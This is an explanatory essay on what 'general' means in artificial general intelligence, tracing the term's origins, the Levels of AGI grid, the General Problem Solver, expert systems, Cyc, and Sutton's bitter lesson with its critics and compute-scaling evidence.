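# Narrow AI, artificial general intelligence and the meaning of "general"

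## Narrow AI, general AI and six meanings of the word "general"

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that can do one task or a small family of tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that could do most or all of the mental work people can do. There is no agreed definition of AGI, but most accounts of how it differs from narrow AI resemble the one in *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). The entry describes AGI as a system that would learn, reason and apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks at a human level or beyond, and might cope with situations it had never met. The institute also notes that people mean different things by "human-level intelligence" and that no accepted test exists.

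A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person but does little else. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not play draughts. Almost everyone agrees that both are narrow. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, to follow instructions. It can translate a contract, explain a proof and draft a poem, with uneven results. Whether it is general depends on what "general" means. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), the journalist George Musser observed that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties.

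### Where the terms come from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which he wrote at the University of Maryland for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper is about weapons technology that might upset the balance between military powers. It defines "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do nearly any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud's examples include running a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. Such a system need not copy the brain or be conscious. It only has to be able to replace human brains at work, so the idea of AGI as a substitute for labour is as old as the term.

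The term spread by a different route. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at and above the human level. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He remembers the book being published in 2005, but Springer's record for *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) dates the hardcover to November 2006. The origin of "narrow AI" is less clear. Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked up the term from one of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's books.

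Goertzel's circle wanted their own term partly because mainstream researchers regarded their aim as disreputable. In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that the field had originally focused on general intelligence, that most researchers had given it up as too difficult, and that colleagues now treated it rather like a perpetual motion machine. Goertzel (2007) estimated that at least 50 out of 2,000 people at an AI conference were by then willing to talk about human-level general intelligence, which he considered progress.

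Researchers also had a substantive disagreement about strategy. Much work on narrow AI rested on the assumption that solving small, well-defined problems one at a time would add up to general intelligence. Pennachin and Goertzel thought this was much less true than their colleagues believed, because the best way to build one mental function in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. They chose as their epigraph a complaint by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, that the field had produced only "dumb specialists in small domains".

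They had other labels to choose from. Goertzel disliked "human-level AI" because it set the goal too low and because he could not see what "human level" would mean for a mind quite unlike a human one. Kurzweil used "strong AI", but its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly rude to the people who had built Deep Blue, and philosophers already used both terms to mean something else.

### Weak and strong AI in Searle's sense

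In 1980, the philosopher John Searle asked whether a machine can have a mind. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, quotes his description of strong AI as the thesis that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", one that literally understands things. Weak AI is the more modest thesis that computers are useful tools for studying minds. Searle accepted weak AI and argued against strong AI.

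Neither thesis concerns the range of tasks a machine can do. Gubrud's systems would not have to be conscious to be general. A chess program that truly understood chess and nothing else would confirm strong AI but still be narrow. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition of AGI because scientists have no agreed way to detect it, and they propose to judge systems by what they can do. Early usage was less clear. Pennachin and Goertzel's description of AGI includes a program with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings", and readers of older texts that use "strong AI" to mean AGI have to check which question the writer had in mind.

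### Breadth, level of performance and the "Levels of AGI" grid

Breadth is separate from skill. Musser's examples are the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. People often conflate breadth and skill in everyday usage. One of the definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) places AGI at the point where AI performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, which requires both complete breadth and superhuman skill.

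Morris and colleagues separate performance from generality in a grid. The rows show performance, which is how a system compares with people at a given task. The columns show generality, which is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. The examples below are theirs, and they call the placement approximate.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
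|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | human workers reached through software, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | an unskilled human, or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; leading LLMs on some tasks | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generators Imagen and Dall-E 2 | none |
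| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | the protein-structure program AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess engine StockFish | none |

A general system reaches a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. Above the first level, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of literate, fluent speakers. A system does not have to perform physical tasks, but it must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, and therefore "Emerging AGI" overall. These ratings do not cover the models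 of 2026.

The grid is most useful for sorting rival definitions. Morris and colleagues place the claim that the language models of 2023 were already AGI in the Emerging row, Legg's definition (a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can) in the Competent row, and OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work, in the Exceptional row. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about a machine but disagree about whether it is AGI because they have different rows in mind.

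The scheme is much weaker as a way to measure systems. Morris and colleagues concede that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scheme with making generality explicit, but finds that it doesn't fully specify how percentiles translate into levels. The paper adds that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of tests, and that both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scheme.

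Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to the columns. They argue that generality is a matter of degree, not a yes-or-no property, and that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is. This objection applies more to the grid than to the definition behind it. The grid has only two columns, so a Go program and a self-driving car fall in the same one, whereas the definition's "range of tasks" can be wider or narrower. Goertzel had also described AGI in 2007 as lying somewhere between narrow AI and a "totally general" intelligence.

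Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five grades above zero:

- G.1: mastery of one specific task. AlphaGo is here.
- G.2: mastery of a closely related set of tasks. They put Waymo's self-driving car here, because driving bundles several tasks together.
- G.3: success in several domains that draw on different mental abilities. ChatGPT-3.5 is here, and so is the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as a web browser.
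- G.4: success in the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: the entire suite of human cognitive tasks.

The finer scale recombines performance and generality, which the grid had separated, because "mastery" and "success" both describe performance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also don't specify what score counts as success. They give ChatGPT-3.5 a fairly high grade for operating successfully across domains, while Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT roughly level with an unskilled human on most tasks. The upper grades also assume that breadth should be measured against human cognition, which is only one of several possible standards.

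### A few technical terms

Most current AI systems are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic that turn an input, such as a sentence or a board position, into an output. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are the network's *weights*, and *training* is the process that sets them. In the simplest case, a computer runs the network on an example, compares the output with the correct answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a great many times. Developers then normally freeze the weights. A chatbot can use information from the current conversation, but the conversation does not change its weights.

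In *reinforcement learning*, a program acts in an environment, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the program to collect more reward over time, without needing correct answers to copy. In a board game, the reward can be as simple as one point for a win.

*Search* means examining possible sequences of steps before choosing one. A chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on. It then scores the positions it reaches and picks the move that leads to the best position if the opponent replies well. Search doesn't require learning, though many strong game programs combine the two.

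A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems with each other or with people. *Compute* is the amount of computation used to train or run a system. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is the claim that general methods that exploit growing compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a domain.

### Six meanings of "general"

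Sutton uses "general" to describe a method, but the G in AGI describes a machine, and writers on AGI disagree about what that machine's generality must cover. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a later volume on the foundations of AGI research, treat the precise definition of AGI as part of what the field studies. At least six meanings of "general" are in use.

- General method: a procedure, such as search or learning, that people can apply to many problems, even if each application yields a specialised program.
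- General system: one finished program that performs many different tasks without anyone rebuilding or retraining it for each.
- General learner: a system that acquires unfamiliar skills efficiently. The skills it already has do not count.
- Human breadth: coverage of the range of human mental abilities, such as memory, reasoning and perception.
- Universal intelligence: success across all computable environments, meaning every situation that a computer program could in principle simulate. Humans do not enter into this definition.
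- Economic breadth: the share of paid human work that a system can do.

DeepMind's AlphaZero program shows how the first two meanings differ. Its learning method is general, because the same procedure produced superhuman play at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In each case the program started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. But each game required its own training run, which produced a separate set of weights, and the network that plays chess cannot play Go. AlphaZero is therefore not a general system, and Morris and colleagues classify it as narrow.

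Language models show the difference between the second meaning and the third. A single chatbot handles many kinds of task with one set of weights, yet Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet first. He wants a system that has read far less than a person and learns much better. The two meanings that measure breadth against people can also diverge. Morris and colleagues point out that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined economic value, so a system could do most paid work and still lack abilities that belong to human intelligence. The extreme case is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an optimal agent for all computable environments. It is as general as the universal meaning allows, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that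 it is uncomputable, so no machine can run it and it has no economic breadth.

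## The General Problem Solver: a general method without expert knowledge

In 1957, forty years before Gubrud wrote of "artificial general intelligence", Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon proposed a program called the General Problem Solver, or GPS. Newell and Simon's thirty-page *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) described it. Most AI programs of the time did one job each, such as playing draughts or proving theorems in logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted one procedure that would work on all such problems, as long as each problem was described in a form the program could use.

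In his 1986 essay *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist John McCarthy credited GPS as the first system to separate setting goals and subgoals from the subject matter of the problem. GPS is therefore an early and unusually pure example of a general method.

### Means-ends analysis, worked on one puzzle

According to *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, a short summary from the University of Texas at Austin, the program works with states, including a starting state and a goal, and operators, which are actions that change one state into another. It also has a procedure for finding the differences between two states and a "table of connections" that pairs each kind of difference with the operators that may reduce it.

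The program uses these parts in a procedure called *means-ends analysis*. It compares the current state with the goal, picks the most important difference, and looks up an operator that reduces it. If the operator's conditions hold, the program applies it. If they don't, meeting those conditions becomes a subgoal, and the program repeats the procedure on that subgoal.

For example, in a standard puzzle, a monkey stands at the door of a room, a box stands by the window, and bananas hang out of reach from the ceiling in the middle. The monkey can walk, push the box, climb onto it and grab the bananas. The programmer ranks the differences from hardest to easiest: what the monkey is holding, where the box is, and where the monkey is.

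1. The goal is a state in which the monkey holds the bananas. The main difference is its empty hand, and the table pairs that difference with grabbing. Grabbing requires the monkey to be on the box and the box to be under the bananas, so the program makes that arrangement a subgoal.
2. Two differences separate the current state from the subgoal, because the box and the monkey are both in the wrong place. The box ranks higher, so the program selects pushing. The monkey has to be beside the box to push it, which gives a second subgoal.
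3. The only difference left in this subgoal is the monkey's position. Walking reduces it and has no unmet conditions, so the monkey walks to the window.
4. Pushing is now possible, and the monkey pushes the box under the bananas.
5. The program returns to the first subgoal. The monkey is still on the floor, so it climbs onto the box.
6. The conditions for grabbing now hold. The monkey grabs the bananas and the problem is solved.

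The ranking matters because fixing a hard difference often disturbs the easy ones, so it makes sense to leave the easy ones until later. If the monkey's position came first, the program would send the monkey to the window and up onto the box, but the box would be in the wrong place and the monkey would have to climb down again.

### Ernst and Newell's test of generality

George Ernst and Newell discussed how to describe tasks to the program in a 1967 conference paper, *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*. Their 1969 book, *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*, reports on eleven kinds of task, including the monkey puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river, measuring water with jugs, simple integration, proving theorems in logic, parsing sentences and continuing a series of letters.

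GPS solved ten of the eleven problems. The exception was the puzzle of crossing each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once, which has no solution. A mathematician can prove this by counting the bridges that meet at each piece of land. GPS could not switch from searching for a solution to looking for such a proof.

GPS solved ten of the eleven problems, but they were small, and people had done much of the work beforehand. For each task, someone had to decide what a state should contain, write the operators and their conditions, and specify the differences that would guide the search. In the monkey puzzle, those choices remove almost everything that would make the situation difficult for a real animal. The description omits the colour of the walls and the weight of the box, because the programmer already knew what was relevant.

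Newell knew this. In an essay for Carnegie Institute of Technology's *Computer Science 1966 Research Review*, he wrote that every successful problem-solving program so far had come from an investigator who chose a task, found a suitable "problem space" (a set of states and operators) and programmed a computer to search it. He worried about where good problem spaces come from.

His best example is a puzzle about a firing squad. A long line of identical soldiers must all fire at the same instant, although each can communicate only with his immediate neighbours. Each soldier is a machine with a fixed number of internal states, too few to count his place in a long line. Robert Balzer, also at Carnegie, found a solution that needed only eight states and took the minimum possible time. He also wrote programs that searched for solutions by adding one rule at a time to a partly specified machine.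 With them he showed that four states were not enough and found variants of the eight-state machine, but only after he had supplied much of the answer himself.

Balzer had thought about the problem in terms of signals travelling down the line, reflecting and crossing, but the description he gave the computer included none of these ideas. Adding some of them to his programs as extra constraints helped, but he could not find a way to express some of the most important ones. With GPS, people still had to do the hard part, which was finding the right way to describe the problem.

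McCarthy later thought that GPS had failed as a general problem solver because problems don't generally take the form of turning one expression into another by fixed rules, and because most of the knowledge needed to solve them doesn't fit into such rules.

### The trade-off between generality and power

Newell described the difficulty as a trade-off between a method's *generality*, the range of problems to which it applies, and its *power*, how efficiently it solves them. Bennett and Dietterich summarise his terms this way in *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, a paper from the mid-1980s.

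They explain the trade-off with simple equations. To solve an equation such as x + 3 = 10, the crudest program generates whole numbers and tests each until one fits. A better program subtracts 3 from both sides and gets 7 immediately. The crude program is slow, but it can try to solve a quite different equation if someone replaces the test. The better program has knowledge of this particular equation built into the part that proposes answers, so it avoids wrong candidates but can't solve anything else.

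The amount of search a general method needs grows quickly with the length of the solution. If b operators are available at every step and the solution takes d steps, there are b^d possible sequences. With ten operators and twelve steps, that is a trillion. Means-ends analysis reduces the number by ignoring operators irrelevant to the current difference, but the reduction depends on the quality of the table of connections.

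AI researchers came to call procedures such as generate-and-test, heuristic search (search guided by rules of thumb) and means-ends analysis *weak methods*. These methods need little knowledge of a subject, so they apply widely. People now often count general-purpose learning as a weak method too. *Strong methods* rely on knowledge of a particular domain and work well only there. These terms are unrelated to Searle's weak and strong AI.

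The trade-off between generality and efficiency is only a tendency. Newell hoped that a proper theory of methods might lead to some that were both general and efficient, and Sutton later judged that the weak methods had proved more effective in the long run. In the 1970s, however, the evidence seemed to favour methods that relied on expert knowledge.

### Feigenbaum and the expert systems

In 1965, Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford began work on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. From this and later projects, he drew a conclusion nearly opposite to the idea behind GPS. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) argued that an intelligent program's power comes mainly from specialist knowledge and only very secondarily from the generality or power of its reasoning. He wrote that programs must be "knowledge-rich, even if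 they are methods-poor".

Feigenbaum argued partly from the limits of human expertise. Humans are the best general problem solvers known, but they perform weakly outside their specialities, and expertise in one field transfers only slightly to another. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. If expert performance came from general reasoning, one would expect more transfer. This is a good argument about expertise, but it explains less about how people acquire it, and Feigenbaum's programs mostly got theirs from engineers who interviewed specialists.

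The result was the *expert system*, a program that applies substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise to solving problems (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986, *Expert Systems*). Feigenbaum's example was PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. Its medical knowledge consisted of 55 if-then rules. One rule was that if a patient has at least mild airway obstruction, at least mild difficulty passing gas from the lungs into the blood, and certain raised lung volumes, there is strong evidence of emphysema.

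Engineers worked with a lung specialist to extract the rules from 100 cases, which took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and less than 20 person-weeks of their own. They then ran PUFF on 150 new cases. Its diagnoses agreed with an expert's in roughly 90% to 100% of them, depending on the disease and on whether diagnoses one grade of severity apart counted as agreement. Feigenbaum's project reported these figures about its own system, and they measure agreement with a specialist, not whether the specialist was right. Even so, PUFF did useful professional work, which GPS had not done.

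Like MYCIN, an earlier Stanford program for diagnosing bacterial infections, PUFF was narrow but still used a general reasoning method. Its engineers built it from MYCIN by replacing the rules about infections with rules about lungs. They kept the reasoning procedure, which worked backwards from a possible conclusion to the rules and measurements that might support it.

Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, defended search on related grounds. He wrote that heuristic search kept turning up in expert systems, and that where it did not, the problems were very easy relative to the knowledge people had put in. He thought the field had broadened to include both search and knowledge, and that the quarrel was over by 1980. Newell warned readers that he was a partisan in this history, but PUFF's borrowed reasoning procedure supports at least part of his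 case.

### Common sense and the Cyc project

Expert systems had a different limitation. MYCIN had many rules for working out which bacterium was causing an illness, but McCarthy pointed out that it could not represent the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow in the body. He also gave the example of canning. Suppose that a container is sterile if it is sealed and all the bacteria inside are dead, and that heat kills bacteria. A person can infer that heating a sealed can will sterilise it. A typical rule-based program could reach that conclusion only by handling the bacteria one at a time, because it could not reason about all the bacteria in the can without a list of them.

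For McCarthy, the main thing missing from AI was a general database of common sense that any program could consult. It would cover the effects of moving objects, what people can be expected to know about their families, and the facts of buying and selling. Nobody knew how to build one, and McCarthy's essay explains some of the reasons:

- Ordinary generalisations have endless exceptions. Birds can fly, but penguins can't, nor can dead birds or birds with their feet set in concrete.
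- Actions leave most things unchanged, and a program needs some way to know that. Painting a block does not move it. Stating every such fact separately becomes hopeless as actions and objects multiply, a difficulty McCarthy named the *frame problem*.
- The right level of detail depends on the situation. "The book is on the table" is clear enough in a kitchen, but a critic can ask what "on" means in a spacecraft.

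By the 1980s, logicians had made progress on the first two with *nonmonotonic reasoning*, which lets a program assume that a bird can fly until it learns of something abnormal about the bird. McCarthy still called the general database elusive, because whenever researchers settled on an axiom, they could think of a situation in which it failed.

In 1984 Douglas Lenat set out to build the database anyway. His project, Cyc, employed people to write down everyday knowledge by hand in a logical language. Lenat hoped that once Cyc knew enough, it could learn much of the rest by reading. The builders dealt with the problem of context by dividing the knowledge into "microtheories", each with its own assumptions. Cyc grew to millions of statements and found some commercial and government uses, but by Lenat's death in 2023 it had not become the broadly intelligent, largely self-teaching system he had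 hoped for.

Common sense may still be possible to write down, since a larger or better organised effort than Cyc might have gone further, but Cyc's history makes it hard to believe that GPS lacked only a stock of facts. A programmer also always had to work out which facts mattered to a new problem and how to describe it to GPS. Means-ends analysis was not limited to puzzles, but being applicable to every subject did not guarantee that it could solve many problems in any of them.

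## Sutton's bitter lesson and the historical record

In the 1970s, expert systems seemed to show that specialist knowledge mattered more than general methods. Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew the opposite conclusion from 70 years of AI research, arguing in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". The essay is barely two pages long and relies on four short case histories and an argument about the cost of computation, without data or equations.

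### The argument of the essay

Sutton starts from a generalised form of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In his version, the cost of each unit of computation falls exponentially. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more compute therefore becomes available, and methods that can use it improve. Researchers nevertheless tend to work as if the compute available to them were fixed, in which case adding knowledge of the subject would be one of the few ways to improve a program.

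Sutton sees the same four steps again and again:

1. Researchers try to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back.
4. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

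The lesson is bitter because researchers preferred the approach that lost. Sutton accepts that knowledge and computation don't have to conflict, but he thinks they do in practice because time spent on one leaves less for the other, because people become committed to their approach, and because built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program until it can no longer take full advantage of general methods.

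Sutton draws two morals. The first is that researchers should value methods that keep improving as compute grows, even when there is already a great deal of it. The two that seem to him to scale this way are search and learning, both weak methods. The second is that researchers should stop writing the contents of minds into programs and build in only "meta-methods" that can discover them. Sutton thinks these contents, such as our ideas about space, objects and symmetries, are endlessly complex because the outside world is. The second moral clearly rules out projects like Lenat's Cyc.

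Sutton has since corrected a cruder reading of the essay, in which more compute is enough by itself. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview, he said that researchers do need "fancy algorithms", but ones that scale with computation and don't depend on ever more human input. He also said that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, since a program can start with some, learn more, and treat what it has learned as prior knowledge from then on. This version is easier to defend than the cruder one but harder to refute, because a clever human invention now counts as evidence for the lesson whenever it scales well.

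### Two methods whose scores cross

Suppose two teams write programs for the same task, scored out of 100. One team builds expert knowledge into its program, which scores 60 however much compute it gets. The other team uses a general learning method that starts at 20 and gains 10 points each time compute doubles. The learning program catches up after four doublings, because 20 + (4 × 10) = 60, and by then it uses 16 times its original compute. This takes six years if compute doubles every 18 months, or two years if it doubles every six months.

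A team with three years of funding should therefore choose expert knowledge if compute grows at the slower pace, because the learning program would reach only 40 in that time. At the faster pace it would reach 80, so the team should choose learning. The result also depends on how much each method gains from more compute. If the knowledge-based program gained 5 points per doubling, the gap would take eight doublings to close, or 12 years at the slower pace. If the learning program levelled off at 50, it would never catch up.

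The lesson ranks methods against each other over the long run. In the example, it implies that learning will eventually beat expert knowledge at this task. We can't infer from it whether a score of 60 is close to human performance, or whether the winning program can do anything else.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks disputed the premise about cost within days of the essay's appearance. In *A Better Lesson*, he pointed out that Moore's law was slowing, and that some computer architects put the doubling time for computation on a single chip at twenty years, up from one. Michael Nielsen, a self-described interested outsider, also expected a slowdown, but guessed that computing power per unit of cost might still grow by a factor of a million (about twenty doublings) or more over the next few decades.

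The compute that developers use has grown much faster than chips have improved. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute budgets of notable AI models grew 4.1-fold a year, doubling roughly every six months. Falling prices explain only part of that growth, since developers have also spent far more. Brooks complained in 2019 that only very large companies could afford to train many of the leading networks. Sutton's conclusion can hold even if chips improve more slowly, as long as somebody is willing to pay for more compute, but that is a weaker basis than the steady fall in cost he started from.

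### Chess and Go

Sutton's first example is chess. Alan Turing's chess procedure, which he had to carry out by hand, looked only two moves ahead. Deep Blue had 480 custom chess chips and could examine about 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov in 1997. Sutton recalls that this dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to use human understanding of the game. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people played.

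Deep Blue's builders set out to test something close to Sutton's claim. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) writes that the team at first emphasised search speed. One of his original goals for Deep Thought, an earlier machine, was to see what would happen if a chess computer like Belle, a previous champion, ran about a thousand times faster.

Yet Deep Blue also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. Nielsen notes that its *evaluation function*, the part that scores positions, used roughly 8,000 features, many of them designed by people who knew the game deeply. One concerned rooks, which are stronger on a file (a column of squares) when no pawn blocks it. If the blocking pawn could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon leave the file, Deep Blue credited the rook with about half the value of an open file. Its designers considered this rule critically important in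 the second game of the 1997 match. Other features came from expert analysis of games that Deep Blue's predecessors had lost.

Nielsen concludes that Deep Blue was a hybrid of search and chess knowledge, and he is right that Sutton's account leaves out the knowledge. Sutton can still reply that Deep Blue's rivals had chess knowledge too, and that Deep Blue differed from them in how much it searched. The later program AlphaZero is a clearer example of Sutton's lesson because it had no hand-built features. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. If so, the hybrid was the best choice at the time, even though a more general method eventually overtook it.

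Go went through the same change about twenty years later. After one move by each player, chess has 400 possible positions and Go has about 130,000, so looking ahead soon takes a great deal of computation. Programmers first tried to avoid search by using human knowledge of the game. Sutton writes that these efforts proved "irrelevant, or worse" once programs searched effectively at scale and learned from self-play. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, estimate that AlphaGo had roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue.

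Go also shows why Sutton's remark about algorithms matters. Thompson and colleagues report that Go programs improved significantly in 2006 with the introduction of Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a move by sampling many possible continuations. People devised this way of searching, but it did not require them to program in expert knowledge of Go, and it could make good use of extra compute.

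### Speech recognition

Sutton's speech recognition example is a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Many entrants used special methods that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used *hidden Markov models*, which treat speech as a series of hidden states, such as parts of phonemes, that each produce certain sounds with certain probabilities. A computer can estimate those probabilities from recordings, then work out which sequence of words most probably produced a new recording.

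By Sutton's account, the statistical methods won, and over the following decades statistics and computation came to dominate language processing. Rogers (2026), in lecture slides on the bitter lesson, quotes the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek as saying, "Every time I fire a linguist, the performance of the speech recognizer goes up." Deep learning later extended the trend, with less built-in knowledge, more compute and much larger training sets.

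Hidden Markov models still rely on human assumptions, because engineers have to decide to treat speech as a chain of states and choose what those states represent. But the engineers no longer had to describe by hand how each sound varies from speaker to speaker, because the models learned this from recordings. The case best supports Sutton's argument as a comparison between more and less reliance on expert knowledge.

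### Vision and the problem of convolution

Early vision programs looked for features that people had chosen. Sutton mentions edges, generalised cylinders and SIFT, a hand-designed way of describing distinctive points in an image so that a program can recognise them again. He says that researchers have since discarded these methods in favour of neural networks that perform much better. The best-known turning point came in 2012, when a network called AlexNet entered the ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (Yousefi and Collins, 2024) gives AlexNet's error rate as 15.3%, more than ten percentage points lower than that of previous models. An error here means that the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses.

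AlexNet was a convolutional network, and Brooks's first objection is that convolution is itself built-in human knowledge. A convolutional network slides a small filter across the image and applies the same weights at every position. Its designers know that a cat in the left corner is still a cat in the right corner, so they make the network apply what it learns about one place everywhere else. A three-by-three filter needs only nine weights for a grey image of any size, while a unit connected separately to every pixel of a 100-by-100 image would need 10,000. Brooks thought that making a network learn this regularity from scratch would be pedantic and would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

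Sutton had anticipated part of this. He writes that modern networks use only convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", meaning built-in assumptions that some changes to an image don't matter. But this concession is hard to reconcile with his second moral, which lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in, because convolution relies on a symmetry. A more defensible rule would allow assumptions that save computation without limiting what a program can eventually learn. A commenter on Brooks's post similarly suggested that built-in knowledge should exclude wrong solutions but not correct ones, and added that it was far from obvious how to achieve this.

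The case for building in knowledge is stronger where data are scarce. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, a way of calculating how subatomic particles behave. Cranmer said that standard deep learning is close to hopeless on some of these problems but works when researchers build in the symmetries of the physics, and that learning without them seems to require vastly more data and compute. The machine-learning researcher Max Welling discussed the relative importance of models, data and compute in TWIML AI's *Gauge Equivariant CNNs, Generative Models, and the Future of AI*. Their relative importance differs from field to field. For example, faster chips let a Go program generate more games, but they don't give a hospital more patients with a rare disease.

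### Whether human effort disappears or moves

More broadly, Brooks objects that Sutton counts only some of the human work. People who no longer write rules still design the network, choose the training procedure and label the examples. Brooks gives the example of a network for self-driving cars that classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in different lighting. Many more labelled images could be added to teach the network about colour, but Brooks calls this "sleight of hand", because humans would still be supplying the knowledge through the labels. He concludes instead that researchers should consider everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity and energy.

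This is a good criticism of any claim that AI has succeeded without human help. It is a weaker objection to Sutton's ranking, because labelling examples and writing rules are different kinds of work. PUFF's engineers had to get a specialist to put what he knew into words, whereas someone who labels a photograph only has to recognise a stop sign, not explain how. A learning method can therefore use knowledge that nobody knows how to write down.

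Human labour can still limit how far such a method scales. Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, makes this point about artificial training data and simulators in the Sequoia Capital interview. If experts have to decide what good data look like, or engineers have to correct a driving simulator whenever it departs from reality, their time becomes the bottleneck. Brooks makes a similar observation, but he wants researchers to acknowledge the human contribution, while Javed wants machines that need less of it because they learn from their own experience.

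### How much progress compute explains

Thompson and colleagues tried to measure the importance of compute directly. They collected records of performance and compute in five fields, fitted a line relating performance to the logarithm of compute, and calculated how much of the variation in performance the line accounted for. The chess data cover programs from 1957 to 2019, with performance given in Elo, a rating system based on game results in which a lead of about 240 points means an expected score of roughly 80%.

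| Field | Data points | Change with ten times the compute | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points higher | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points higher | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 for each forecast length | error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit lower | 73% to 94% |
| Protein structure prediction | 5 | 6.7 points higher on a 100-point scale | 87% |
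| BP's offshore oil exploration | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85%, after removing the trend over time |

These results follow the same pattern as the imaginary learning program's scores. Multiplying compute by a fixed factor adds a roughly constant amount to performance, so steady progress requires exponential growth in compute. In chess, each doubling of compute adds about 73 Elo points.

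The percentages credited to compute include some of the gains from better algorithms, because both improved over the same decades and the calculations include only compute. Thompson and colleagues say the weather result reflects compute together with the algorithms needed to use it. They defend a causal interpretation by pointing to engineering experiments, such as running a forecast for longer to see whether it improves. Those experiments show that compute helps, but not that it accounts for 88% of progress in chess. Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single ordinary PC of 1994, which shows how much chess algorithms have improved.

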